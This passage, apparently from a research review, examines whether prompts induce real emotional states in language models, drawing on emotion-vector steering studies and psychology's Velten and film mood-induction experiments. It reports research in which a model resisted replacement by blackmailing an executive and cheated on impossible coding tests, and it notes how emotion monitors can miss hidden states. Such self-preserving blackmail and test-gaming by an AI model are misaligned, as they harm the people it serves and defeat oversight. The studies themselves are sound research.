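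The vector could still represent either fear or danger, because an overdose involves both. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the method cannot separate a representation of an emotion from a representation of the situations that usually go with it. The Tylenol test rules out a response to vocabulary, but a vector for "someone is in danger" would also pass it.

### Effects on preferences

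If the vectors represent something that matters to the Assistant, they should also be related to its choices. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between the two in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being "trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities tended to score higher if the "blissful" vector was more active while Claude read them (r = 0.71), and lower if the "hostile" vector was more active (r = −0.74).

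They then added emotion vectors to the tokens of half the activities and left the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors tested, the more positively a vector's activation had originally correlated with preference, the more steering with it tended to raise preference (r = 0.85).

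The preference test used strong steering, at 0.5, meaning that each added vector was half as long as a typical activation. Claude's descriptions of the activities under steering suggest that this distorted its reading of them. With the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3, Claude called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its answer to the same question no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore come from Claude failing to register what the option was.

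The link between emotion and preference may also differ between models. In Sonnet 4.5, vectors for pleasant emotions tended to be associated with preferred activities, while vectors for high-intensity emotions tended not to be. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* cites a later analysis in the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In that analysis, activations on preferred tasks correlated with intensity (0.35 to 0.43 across models) but inconsistently with pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). According to the system card, the probes were tracking engagement more than positive feeling.

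### Effects on misaligned behaviour

The experiments on misaligned behaviour used much weaker steering. In one, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. At a strength of 0.05, steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72% and steering against "calm" raised it to 66%. Steering against "desperate" or towards "calm" reduced it to 0%.

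The effect depended on the particular emotion, not just on whether it was negative. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail. A little "angry" increased it, but with a lot of "angry" Alex exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

In a second experiment, Claude received seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. Steering from −0.1 to +0.1 along the "desperate" vector increased cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Steering over the same range along the "calm" vector reduced it from about 65% to about 10%. Steering against "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters, but when steered towards "desperate", the model sometimes cheated with composed reasoning and no visible emotion.

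This is the study's best evidence for a functional state. No prompt asked for desperation and the text did not display it, yet the model's choices changed in a way that makes sense for a desperate person. Vectors extracted from stories about fictional characters can therefore affect more than writing style. By contrast, Sun and Zhang's forgiveness direction made the model sound more forgiving but choose less forgivingly.

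The experiments are less informative about instructed prompts, because Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether a direction extracted from a system prompt such as "be desperate" matches the story vector. The blackmail experiment also shows how hard it is to find behaviour that is free of portrayal. The system prompt assigned the role of Alex, so the desperate "Assistant" was already playing a part, as someone who thinks that all behaviour is portrayal would expect.

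### Whose emotion the vectors follow

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the Assistant has its own emotion representations by having a model write dialogues between a human and an AI, each assigned a random emotion. They extracted separate vectors for each speaker's emotion on each speaker's turns. The vectors for the Assistant's emotion on its own turns closely resembled those for the human's emotion on the human's turns. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. The model therefore seems to use one set of directions for whoever is speaking, and the story vectors are closest to this set.

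It uses a second, nearly orthogonal set of vectors for the emotions of the other person in the conversation. Steering with a present-speaker vector made Claude express the emotion, while steering with an other-speaker vector often made it react to that emotion in someone else. The other-speaker vector for fear, for example, produced reassurance. This helps to interpret the earlier finding that vectors for a trait in the model and for the same trait in a user are often nearly orthogonal. The trait instruction could have caused that separation, but in the dialogues the emotions of both speakers came from the same kind of text, so a change of speaker appears to be enough to produce it.

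The representations also seem to predate the Assistant. When the researchers applied the story vectors to Claude's base model, the activations correlated with those of the post-trained model at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones. Post-training had made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The comparison assumes that each vector represents the same concept in both models.

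All of this supports shared machinery, but the same vectors are poor records of a lasting state. They follow the emotion most relevant to the current or next few words. The researchers wrote texts in which two people feel different emotions. When a later sentence referred to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again. Similarly, when Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end.

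Sofroniew and colleagues found no activity in the model that persists the way a person's sadness does when they read a cheerful sentence after terrible news. They point out that a transformer may not need persistent activity, because attention can retrieve an earlier emotion whenever it becomes relevant. An emotion retrieved this way could still meet the functional definition, which requires effects on later behaviour but not constant activity. However, a probe that reads the wrong token would miss it.

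### Hidden and deflected emotion

The researchers then looked for a probe that could identify a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the speaker was showing it. They created transcripts under five conditions, each beginning with a preamble that described a character's emotional state, and trained one classifier on all of them to choose between 15 emotions. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On held-out transcripts, the classifier did much better:

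| How the character's emotion relates to the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shown naturally | 71.3% |
| Hidden behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Not shown, in a conversation on a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Not shown, while telling a story about other emotions | 76.0% |
| Not shown, while discussing someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

This classifier failed on ordinary text, although it looks like a detector of inner states. When the researchers ran it over a large collection of natural documents, even the highest-scoring passages contained little recognisable emotion, and the activations were very weak. They suspect that it had learned peculiarities of its training data.

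The preamble is a likely cause. It stated the character's emotion, which attention can carry forward just as it carries a system prompt. In the neutral-topic condition, the researchers added preambles to emotionally neutral conversations, so the preamble was the only clue to the right answer, and the classifier still did almost six times better than chance. In the other conditions, the author of the text knew the emotion and may have left traces of it in the wording. A classifier that mostly recovers a stated emotion would have nothing to recover in natural documents, which have no such preamble.

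In a related experiment, researchers generated dialogues in which a character feels one of the 15 emotions but displays another, with 100 examples of each of the 210 combinations. In one, Cameron has just been passed over for promotion and is privately desperate, but calmly tells a colleague that the right person got the job. If portrayal and state shared a single representation, the vector for Cameron's hidden desperation should resemble the story vector for desperation.

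Sofroniew and colleagues' vectors for hidden emotions, which they call "emotion deflection" vectors, had very low cosine similarity to the story vectors for the same emotions. About 80% of their length remained after the researchers removed nearly everything the story vectors could account for. They were most active where a text implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express, such as when someone says "I am not angry".

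Steering supported this interpretation. When Claude continued a scene about David, whose life is in danger because of a debt, David normally admitted that he was afraid. When Claude was steered towards fear deflection, David insisted that he was not afraid of anything. In the blackmail scenario, the anger-deflection vector became active as Alex wrote its polite, threatening email, while the ordinary "angry" vector stayed low. Yet steering with deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often Alex blackmailed. A vector for suppressed anger would probably have had a larger effect, so these vectors seem to represent the act of covering up an emotion. They are not perfectly specific, since they also respond to some very positive prompts for unexplained reasons.

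These results rule out the simplest version of the shared-representation view, in which each emotion has one direction that is active whenever a character has that emotion. A monitor that used only the story vector for anger could miss an angry character who is being polite.

### How far open-model replications agree

Anthropic did not release the code, the stories or the model, so other researchers rebuilt the method for open models. The best-supported result is that the vectors differ most along an axis of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is). In Sonnet 4.5, positions on this axis correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude write 205,200 new stories and found a correlation of 0.72 in the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. *The Geometry of Emotion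 Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 in six Gemma 2 models of different sizes, with and without instruction tuning.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. The axis appeared at quite different depths, however. In Apertus it emerged only in the second half of the model, while in Gemma it was strong early on and then faded.

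Arousal, the intensity of an emotion, replicated less well. It correlated with the second axis at 0.66 in Sonnet 4.5. Van der Ben and colleagues got at most 0.21 with stories written by Apertus and 0.45 with those written by Gemma, whichever of the two models processed them. Hollowell reached 0.67, but only with the full list of emotions and in later layers, and so did not count arousal as replicated.

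Agreement on valence is weak evidence about states. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves expected that even simple word embeddings, fixed lists of numbers that stand for words, might show a similar structure. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's embeddings, but an arousal correlation of only 0.18, before any layer had processed the stories.

The tests on unnamed emotions gave mixed results. With Hollowell's original scoring rule, the Gemma vectors identified the intended emotion in none of the 12 scenarios. Correcting for differences in the vectors' baseline activity put the right emotion among the top 15 in all 12, but Hollowell introduced the correction after seeing the failure and does not count the result as a finding. Hollowell also took the readings at the end of the user's message, where the signal had been weaker in Claude too. Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion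 Vector Part I*, used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and identified the right emotion in 9 of 12 scenarios, choosing among 12 vectors. Changing a number in the prompt, such as the dose of Tylenol, shifted the vectors' activity in the expected direction in 19 of 24 cases. Correlations with preference were also close to Claude's, at 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile".

Hong's experiment did not replicate the steering result. Across 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's association with preference and the effect of steering with it was −0.962, compared with +0.85 in Claude. Only three vectors moved preferences in the expected direction. The shifts were tiny. The "content" vector lowered scores by 4.6 points and the "hostile" vector raised them by 0.7, while the most and least preferred categories were 689 points apart.

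Hong takes the size of the correlation as confirmation that the vectors have causal effects, and attributes the reversed sign to Llama's safety training, which would make a positively steered model avoid unsafe activities more. But Hong's earlier, smaller run on the same Llama model, with 30 emotions, gave a correlation of +0.868, and all ten vectors moved preferences in the expected direction. Safety training was the same in both runs, so it cannot explain the reversal by itself. Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues did any steering. The causal evidence for the shared view therefore still comes mostly from Claude, while results from the open models mainly confirm how the emotions are arranged.

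### Whose state a shared representation marks

Even if the causal results hold up in other models, they face an objection from Zare (2026) in *Functional Emotion Without Character*: fear represented inside a model need not be the model's own. It may belong to someone in a story, to the user or to a persona the model has adopted. Steering does not settle whose fear it is, because a representation of what fear is like is part of how the model predicts text, and so will affect any text it writes. The generality that supports the shared-representation view also makes the representation uninformative about who is afraid.

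Sofroniew and colleagues' data illustrate the difficulty. In the blackmail transcript, the "desperate" vector is active when the executive begs a colleague to keep the affair quiet, and again when Alex decides to use it against him. They also searched transcripts from Claude's training for strong emotion activations, and found that most came from role-play and other text meant to be emotional, or from material Claude was only reading. An alarm set to go off at high desperation would respond to all of these.

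The present-speaker vectors reduce the ambiguity because they separate the Assistant from the user. But they do not help when the Assistant writes a frightened character's lines, because the Assistant is then the present speaker while the fear belongs to the character.

Sofroniew and colleagues reply that it would be a mistake to dismiss the representations as "just" character simulation, because the Assistant is itself a character, and whatever shapes that character shapes what the model does. This is a good reason to think the vectors matter for safety, but it doesn't help a monitor identify which character an activation belongs to.

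Zare argues that evidence of a system's own emotion would have to track the system's history and circumstances, beyond what it has learned about human emotions from text. The closest evidence in the Claude study is a programming transcript in which the "desperate" vector rises after each failed attempt and falls once a cheat passes the tests. But the vector came from stories about people in trouble, and it might rise and fall in the same way if Claude were reading about a programmer whose code kept failing.

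## The Velten procedure and the dispute over whether it changes mood

The compliance view and the shared-representation view both make general claims about instructed prompts. A third position is that the answer depends on the procedure. One prompt may put a model into a state that changes its later choices, while another produces only the requested words, so researchers have to test each one experimentally.

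Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier. To study how mood affects memory or judgement, they need to make people happy or sad for a short time, and the standard methods for this are called mood induction procedures. Some openly ask subjects to feel a certain way. Subjects who then report sadness may be sad, or they may be giving the answer they think the researcher wants. Psychologists use the term *demand characteristics* for the cues in an experiment that reveal what result the researcher expects.

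Much of the argument has been about a procedure that Emmett Velten published in 1968. It closely resembles a trait prompt because it uses written instructions and first-person sentences. The experiments make it likely that the procedure changes many people's moods, but they provide less clear evidence on whether the change comes from the sentences or from the request to feel something.

### What the subjects read

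*A laboratory task for induction of mood states* (Velten, 1968) tested whether the meaning of sentences could influence mood. Each mood had a set of 60 statements, which subjects read one at a time. *Mood Induction Effects on Short- and Long-Term Affective States* (Di Fazio, 1989) reprints the elation set, which starts with "Today is neither better nor worse than any other day" and works up to "God, I feel great!" The depression set includes "Everything seems utterly futile and empty" and ends with "I want to go to sleep and never wake up". A control group read facts unrelated to mood, such as "Utah is the Beehive State".

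Subjects in Di Fazio's version first read several instruction cards. They had to read each statement silently, then aloud, and then go over it repeatedly "with the determination and willingness to really believe it". They could repeat the words or picture a scene in which they would feel that way. According to the cards, the process resembles hypnosis, and subjects should not check whether a statement is true of their own lives.

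Experimenters therefore ask for the mood explicitly, but they ask subjects to feel it and not just show it. This puts the procedure between an instructed portrayal and an induced state. The dispute is about whether subjects who try to feel the mood end up feeling it or only act as if they do.

### Comparing readers with actors

Nobody disputes that the statements change what people report. In one replication that Di Fazio describes, subjects who read the depression set rated their happiness at 41.4 on average, compared with 76.0 for those who read the elation set. But a questionnaire is easy to fake, so Velten also measured behaviour. The seven outcomes included writing speed, decision time and the number of spontaneous remarks during the test. According to *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures* (Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues, 2019), the elation group reported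 a better mood, wrote faster and made more remarks than the other groups, but the groups did not differ on a test of ambiguous perception.

The behavioural results are weaker for depression. Walsh, in a thesis on the procedure, lists Velten's experiment among those where writing speed did not differ between the depression group and controls. Later experiments found an effect when they compared each person's speed before and after the induction, which accounts for some people normally writing faster than others.

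Writing speed is also a doubtful test of faking, because someone acting depressed might well write slowly on purpose. Velten therefore added two groups of subjects who had to act elated or depressed. If actors and readers score differently on a measure, acting alone cannot explain the readers' scores.

In 1981, Alloy, Abramson and Viscusi found that subjects under a demand to appear depressed responded differently from subjects who had gone through the real depression induction. In Di Fazio's account, the subjects under demand sometimes exaggerated on measures that are easy to fake, such as questionnaires, and sometimes changed in the wrong direction on less obvious measures, such as writing. Subjects who had gone through the induction responded much as depressed people do. Clark's wider review, *On the induction of depressed mood in the laboratory* (1983), similarly concluded that the procedure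 reproduces many effects of natural depressed mood, including some that subjects probably cannot fake.

This is the best evidence that the procedure does more than elicit a performance, but it isn't conclusive. People told to act depressed may try harder than people who go along with what the researcher seems to want, and that extra effort could explain their exaggerated questionnaire answers. The reversed behaviour is harder to explain this way, since trying harder should not make someone change in the wrong direction.

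The comparison can also wrongly suggest that readers faked their mood. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues cite the argument that people who can imitate a mood when asked will not necessarily do so unasked. Even a perfect match between actors and readers would therefore show only that the readers could have faked it.

When the subject is a model, a difference between an acting condition and an induction condition would rule out the idea that the induction produces only the model's ordinary imitation of the trait. This holds only if the model has not learned how the trait should affect the measure. That condition is harder to meet with a model than with undergraduates, because a model may have learned from the psychology literature that depressed people write more slowly.

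In Di Fazio's own experiment, 120 people aged 20 to 74 received either the positive or the negative statements, with or without music. Their current mood changed, and so did some of their answers about their lives in general, but their scores on a life satisfaction scale did not. A subject trying to appear miserable could easily have lowered those scores too. But the experiment had no acting group, and an actor might also have known that a passing bad mood should not affect life satisfaction. A similar result in a model would rule out a general tendency to give gloomier answers to everything.

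### People who do not respond

According to Clark, between 30% and 50% of subjects fail to respond to the procedure. The share depends on the criterion. Di Fazio reports an experiment in which 54% of subjects met the criterion, a change of at least 20 points out of 100 in ratings of despondency. In another experiment, 70% responded.

These figures fit either explanation. Some people may be hard to make sad by reading sentences, and some may be less willing to please a researcher. The figures also show why an experiment needs a manipulation check, which measures whether the procedure produced the intended condition.

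If researchers use self-reports to decide which participants to keep, they keep anyone who reports the intended mood, whether or not their mood changed. The standard recipe for trait directions has the same weakness, since a judge keeps the answers that display the trait. A high pass rate with the judge would show only that the model had not ignored the prompt.

### Telling subjects to expect the opposite

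Polivy and Doyle (1980) doubted that Velten's acting groups had settled the matter. According to Di Fazio, they repeated all five of Velten's groups (elation, depression, neutral and the two acting groups) and added two more. The new groups read the normal elation or depression statements, but were first told that people who read them tend to feel the opposite emotion. This "counter-demand" instruction contradicts the effect the procedure is meant to produce.

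If subjects only follow the researcher's stated expectation, a counter-demand instruction should reverse the effect. If the statements work regardless of expectations, the instruction should make no difference. Instead, the counter-demand groups showed no significant change in either direction and behaved much like the neutral group. Polivy and Doyle concluded that the researcher's expectations could be altering the subjects' behaviour.

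A simple sum shows how little this settles about the mood itself. Let $s$ be the effect of a real change in mood, $q$ the effect of the expectation that the statements convey by themselves, and $r$ the effect of hearing that they do the opposite. Suppose that these effects add up. The counter-demand result is then

$$s + q - r \approx 0$$

so $r$ is about as large as $s$ and $q$ together. If the full effect is 10 points, for example, hearing the opposite prediction takes away 10. But the 10 points could come entirely from a real mood ($s = 10$, $q = 0$) or entirely from the subjects' guess about what "I feel great" is supposed to do ($s = 0$, $q = 10$). Anyone can see what mood that sentence suggests, so $q$ need not be small.

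The stated expectation may also affect the mood itself. A person who expects gloomy sentences to cheer them up may read them with more detachment and so never become sad. The effect would then disappear even though the ordinary procedure produces real sadness.

Di Fazio says that Buchwald, Strack and Coyne (1981) reported evidence similar to Polivy and Doyle's. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues say that the tests of demand by Velten and by Buchwald and colleagues gave mixed results. By 1986, the findings of 46 experiments were inconsistent on both whether the procedure worked and how much demand contributed.

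Suppose a prompt normally makes a model hostile, but adding the claim that such texts make models friendlier removes the effect. This would show that the effect depends at least partly on what result the model infers is expected, but it would not show that the original hostility was a performance.

### Keeping the request and changing the statements

A more direct approach is to keep the instruction to feel a mood but remove the sentences meant to produce it. Finegan and Seligman (1995), in *In defense of the Velten mood introduction procedure*, did this with a placebo design. They instructed some subjects to feel a positive mood and others to feel a negative one, but had both groups read the same neutral statements. If the instruction alone could change people's answers, the two groups should have differed.

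The positive and negative groups that received the real statements differed in depression, anxiety and hostility. The groups that did not receive them did not differ from each other, or from subjects who received the ordinary neutral procedure. After running a second study to exclude two other explanations, Finegan and Seligman concluded that the procedure has genuine effects on mood.

The placebo result is good evidence against the simplest demand explanation, in which subjects report whatever mood the researcher names. But the placebo may have created a weaker demand than the real procedure. A person told to feel elated while reading that Utah is the Beehive State could reasonably conclude that the sentences are not expected to work. The emotional statements, unlike the neutral ones, also repeat the expected answer dozens of times.

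An equivalent result in a model would show that the request alone is not enough to cause the change. The usual trait recipe cannot test this, because a prompt such as "be cruel" contains only the request. A researcher could instead combine the same request with either cruel or neutral text and compare the model's later behaviour.

According to Di Fazio, Snyder and White (1982) rejected a related possibility, that the statements merely signal which mood subjects should produce for themselves. Subjects may well know which mood the researcher expects, but they have to read the statements for the procedure to work.

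Riskind, Rholes and Eggers (1982) compared depressing statements about the reader's worth ("I am worthless") with depressing statements about bodily sluggishness ("I feel listless"). The statements about worth had a stronger effect on the recall of negative life experiences. The requested mood was low in both cases, so a theory based only on the requested mood does not predict the difference.

Besides mood, the content of the sentences could also explain the result. A sentence about being worthless may bring failures to mind because it is about failure, whether or not it makes the reader sad. In a model, a difference of this kind would rule out an effect of the request alone, but the words of the prompt could still explain it, a problem that also applies to trait directions.

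### Statements that subjects do not believe

Walsh tried to separate changes in mood from demand effects by varying how believable the statements were. If the statements work by changing how people see themselves, believable ones should have a larger effect, whereas believability should matter less if subjects are responding to the obvious purpose of the experiment.

Walsh first had 62 students rate how believable Velten's elation and depression statements were. Walsh then chose the 20 most and 20 least believable from each set, along with 20 neutral ones, and randomly assigned 85 other students to one of these five groups of statements. The students had 30 seconds for each statement. Before and after the procedure, they filled in mood questionnaires and did tests of motor speed, such as writing numbers backwards from 100.

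Believability made no consistent difference. Vigour scores, for example, fell by 5.9 points with the believable depressing statements and by 5.7 with the unbelievable ones, and rose by 0.2 in the neutral group. Motor speed did not differ between the groups. Walsh considered the equal effect of the two kinds of depressing statement consistent with demand, since something other than believability could then explain the self-reported changes.

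The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. In a second experiment, 100 new students gave the "believable" and "unbelievable" elation statements almost the same ratings, 3.0 and 3.1 on a seven-point scale. The first group of raters had given them 2.9 and 3.9. The students in the first experiment may not have seen much difference either, in which case there was no reason to expect the statements to have different effects.

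The neutral group was also hard to compare with the others. Despite random assignment, it began with an average depression score of 15.6, while the other groups averaged between 5 and 6. Its score then improved by 3.5 points, more than in either elation group. People who start with unusually high scores tend to score closer to average the next time, so the statements may not have caused this improvement.

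Walsh points out that the lack of a behavioural effect may come from using only 20 statements. Schare and Lisman (1984), in *Self-statement induction of mood*, gave 72 subjects either 25 or 50 statements and found a larger effect with 50. This fits a mood that builds up gradually, but a longer set also gives subjects more reminders of what the researcher expects.

If the believability of the statements made no difference to a model, their effect could not depend on the model accepting them as true. A stronger effect from a longer text would rule out the possibility that the first sentence alone produces the full effect.

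### Keeping the request and removing the statements

Finegan and Seligman's results suggest that the statements are necessary, but other experiments suggest that people can enter a mood without them. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of four procedures for making people anxious or sad: an instruction to enter the mood, the instruction with Velten statements, the instruction with music, and all three together. Every procedure changed self-reports and behaviour, and none was reliably more effective than the others.

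With only 15 people per procedure, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Two groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The whole effect of a typical mood induction is roughly one standard deviation, so the statements could have added a good deal to the effect without the experiment detecting it.

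Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues returned to the question with larger samples. They first tested the statements individually, since a weak set would make the comparison unfair. In this study, 106 people tried to experience each of 80 statements and rated how they felt from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy). Ratings averaged 6.84 for positive statements and 3.15 for negative ones. The second study used the 15 most effective statements of each kind.

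They also corrected a flaw in Velten's controls. The emotional statements are about the reader, while the neutral ones are about places or animals, so any difference in their effects could come from thinking about oneself. The new neutral set included sentences about the reader, such as "I buy groceries just like everyone else". In the second study, these had about the same effect on mood as neutral facts. The same result in a model would rule out first-person wording alone as the source of the difference.

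The second study randomly assigned 445 people to seven groups. Everyone was told to enter a happy, sad or neutral mood, watched a four-minute video and then listened to four minutes of music. The happy video was a comic song from *The Lion King*, and the sad one was the father's death in the same film. During the music, some people read Velten statements and others closed their eyes. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

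| Group | Rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad, eyes closed (74 people) | Sadness | 0.76 | 1.80 |
| Sad, Velten statements (68 people) | Sadness | 0.76 | 1.51 |
| Happy, eyes closed (66 people) | Joviality | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| Happy, Velten statements (65 people) | Joviality | 1.54 | 2.21 |

Compared with the neutral procedures, the happy ones raised joviality by 1.35 standard deviations and the sad ones raised sadness by 1.28. But the statements added no detectable benefit. Across all three conditions combined, sadness rose slightly more with closed eyes than with statements that referred to the reader.

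Both groups also had the video and the music, so this result does not show that an instruction alone is enough. It shows only that the statements are unnecessary when combined with the video and music, and they could still have an effect on their own. Westermann, Spies and colleagues (1996), in *Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures*, found films and stories the most effective method overall, so the video may have left little for the statements to add.

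It also relied entirely on self-reports. The researchers asked for honest answers and controlled for social desirability, the tendency to present oneself favourably, which did not explain the effects. However, social desirability would normally make people report less sadness, whereas wanting to help a researcher who expects sadness would make them report more.

One way to reconcile these results with the placebo study is to suppose that an instruction to feel sad can produce real sadness, but only when subjects are able to remember or imagine something sad. A person listening to sad music with closed eyes can think about a loss, while a person who has to repeat facts about Utah has less opportunity to do so. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly.

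If removing the first-person statements from a prompt did not change a model's behaviour, the statements would not be necessary for that behaviour. The remaining instruction could still have either induced a state or elicited a performance.

### Assigning moods to whole groups

Some mood experiments contain a statistical error that can make an ineffective procedure look effective. Because it is easier to run the Velten procedure on a group than on one person at a time, a researcher might put one group in a sad condition and another in a happy condition, then analyse the results as if each person had been independently assigned. Sinclair, Mark and colleagues (1994) warn in *Toward a Multiple-Method View of Mood Induction* that this inflates the rate of Type I errors, or false positives.

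The reason is that people in the same room share more than the induction. If someone in the sad group laughs, or the room is too hot, everyone there may be affected. Twenty similar answers then partly reflect one event, but the analysis counts them as 20 separate pieces of evidence. If $m$ is the number of people in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between members of the same group, the variance of a condition's average is larger than the analysis assumes by a factor of

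$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With groups of 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The true standard error is about 1.7 times the reported one, so a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them about 25% of the time.

Even with a correct analysis, a researcher who has all the sad subjects in one room knows which result to expect from them and may treat them differently. Sinclair and colleagues therefore modified the procedure so that people in the same session could be randomly assigned to different moods. Walsh did the same, running sessions of 10 to 20 people from all five conditions and giving everyone identical instructions.

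Sinclair and colleagues used a modified procedure that included an incubation period, and found mood changes that lasted up to 35 minutes, through several intervening tasks. Polivy and Doyle had found that the effects of the original procedure were short-lived. A lasting change is some evidence of a state, since subjects have less reason to keep performing once they have moved on to other tasks. For a model, persistence would show that the effect isn't limited to the next answer, but the original instruction may still be in its context. The test is more informative if the researcher removes the instruction first.

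Trait extraction can involve the same statistical error. Wu and Henriksson's five wordings and 20 questions give 100 answers per side before filtering. But the researcher assigns the trait through the wording, and all 20 answers under one wording share its peculiarities. If those answers have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 answers carry about as much information as 34 independent ones. Asking more questions under the same five wordings helps less and less, because it does not average out those peculiarities. Writing a separate prompt for each question would come closer to assigning people individually.

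## Film clips and autobiographical recall

In the Velten procedure, the experimenter names a mood and supplies the sentences meant to produce it. With a film clip, the experimenter still supplies the emotional material but need not mention a mood. In autobiographical recall, the experimenter names the mood and subjects draw the material from their own past. Both film clips and recall still give subjects cues about the expected result, but the cues differ, so comparing the two procedures helps distinguish a change in mood from a willingness to report one.

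### What subjects are told

In the simplest film procedure, participants only watch a scene. Mageras, McGinn and Quigley (2026), in *Inducing Positive Affect and Orientations to Happiness*, showed 166 people online a clip of two and a half to four minutes from *Almost Famous*, *Dead Poets Society* or *When Harry Met Sally*. Participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100 before and after the clip. They also rated their sadness, anxiety and calm, partly to make the study's purpose less obvious. Other researchers explicitly tell participants to get into the mood of the film, which reveals the purpose.

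Autobiographical recall nearly always reveals the target emotion to the subject. Fernández-Pérez, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation*, describe the usual instructions. Subjects think of an event in which they felt a certain emotion, concentrate on details such as the place and the people present, and try to relive what they thought and felt. They may write the memory down or tell it to an interviewer, and have one to ten minutes to do so.

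The purpose of a film is harder to guess, but many experiments make it easy by showing each participant clips meant to induce different emotions. Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2019), in *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?*, reviewed 45 studies that used positive, negative and neutral clips. In 33 of them, every participant watched all the clips. Someone who rates their mood after a comedy and again after a death scene can work out what the researcher expects.

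### How much reported mood changes

Westermann and colleagues' 1996 meta-analysis combined 250 effects of 11 mood-induction procedures, from studies published between 1975 and 1990. Films and stories were the most effective at inducing both positive and negative moods, especially when experimenters told subjects to enter the mood. *Experimental inductions of emotional states and their effectiveness* (Gerrards-Hesse, Spies and Hesse, 1994) reviewed nearly 250 studies and also recommended films and stories. For elation, only giving people a gift did comparably well. For depression, it recommended films alongside imagination, Velten statements, and success or failure on a task. The two reviews cover overlapping years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

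The averages are probably too high. A later reanalysis of Westermann and colleagues' data found a mean correlation of 0.37 between induction and mood in papers that set out to test a procedure, and 0.48 in papers that used the procedure to study something else. With groups of equal size, these correlations correspond to differences of about 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations. A likely reason for the gap is that journals seldom publish studies of, for example, mood and memory if the induction did not change participants' mood.

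*The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020) is the largest recent meta-analysis, covering 874 samples and 53,509 people. The average effect was 1.32 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after an induction scores higher than about 91% of people without one. The average effect was 1.59 for negative inductions and 0.91 for positive ones, according to Mageras and colleagues' summary. Films with explicit instructions about emotion again had the largest effects overall.

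Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues found a similar difference for films alone. Compared with neutral clips, negative clips changed ratings of pleasantness by 1.69 standard deviations and positive clips by 1.22. (Their abstract gives 1.49 for negative clips, but their results section gives 1.49 as the average over all effects.) The results for positive clips showed signs of publication bias, so 1.22 may be an overestimate.

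This difference can arise even if negative material is no more powerful, because most people arrive in a fairly good mood. Participants in *Emotion Elicitation* (Uhrig, Trautmann and colleagues, 2016) rated their initial mood at 6.3 out of 9 on average, which left 2.7 points for improvement and 5.3 for decline. Neutral clips can add to the imbalance. Many are nature documentaries, which people may find relaxing, so a happy film is compared with something already slightly pleasant. The difference also doesn't show whether the moods are real, since someone who was only pretending would have the same room on the scale.

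Some film clips induce emotion only weakly. Uhrig and colleagues found that six-second clips produced weaker emotions than still pictures shown for the same time. Mageras and colleagues' longer clips raised happiness by only 0.43 standard deviations, and a sizeable share of participants reported no increase. Their study had no neutral clip, so part of this effect could come from participants rating their mood twice.

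### Why an instruction to enter the mood increases the effect

Instructing viewers to enter the mood could help a film induce it. People often watch a sad scene with some detachment, thinking about the acting or about what they will do afterwards. Someone who is trying to feel sad may pay closer attention, identify with the character or remember a similar loss.

The instruction to feel sad could also change only the subject's answers, since reporting no sadness would mean admitting failure at the task. Both explanations predict higher ratings, and both could be true of the same person.

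A further problem is that Westermann and colleagues compared different studies, so researchers who gave the instruction may also have chosen more moving films or more sensitive questionnaires. Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues tested a dozen features of film experiments, including sound, group size and the number of clips, but they did not test the instruction. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues' comparison of Velten statements with closed eyes cannot show the instruction's effect either, because everyone in it was told to enter a mood.

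A better experiment would extend Finegan and Seligman's placebo design to films by randomly assigning people to watch a sad or neutral film, with or without an instruction to feel sad. If the instruction raised reported sadness equally for both films, it would not be helping the sad film induce sadness. A larger increase with the sad film could mean that the instruction did help, but it could also occur because the neutral film, like their neutral statements, created a weaker demand to report sadness.

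### Behaviour and physiology

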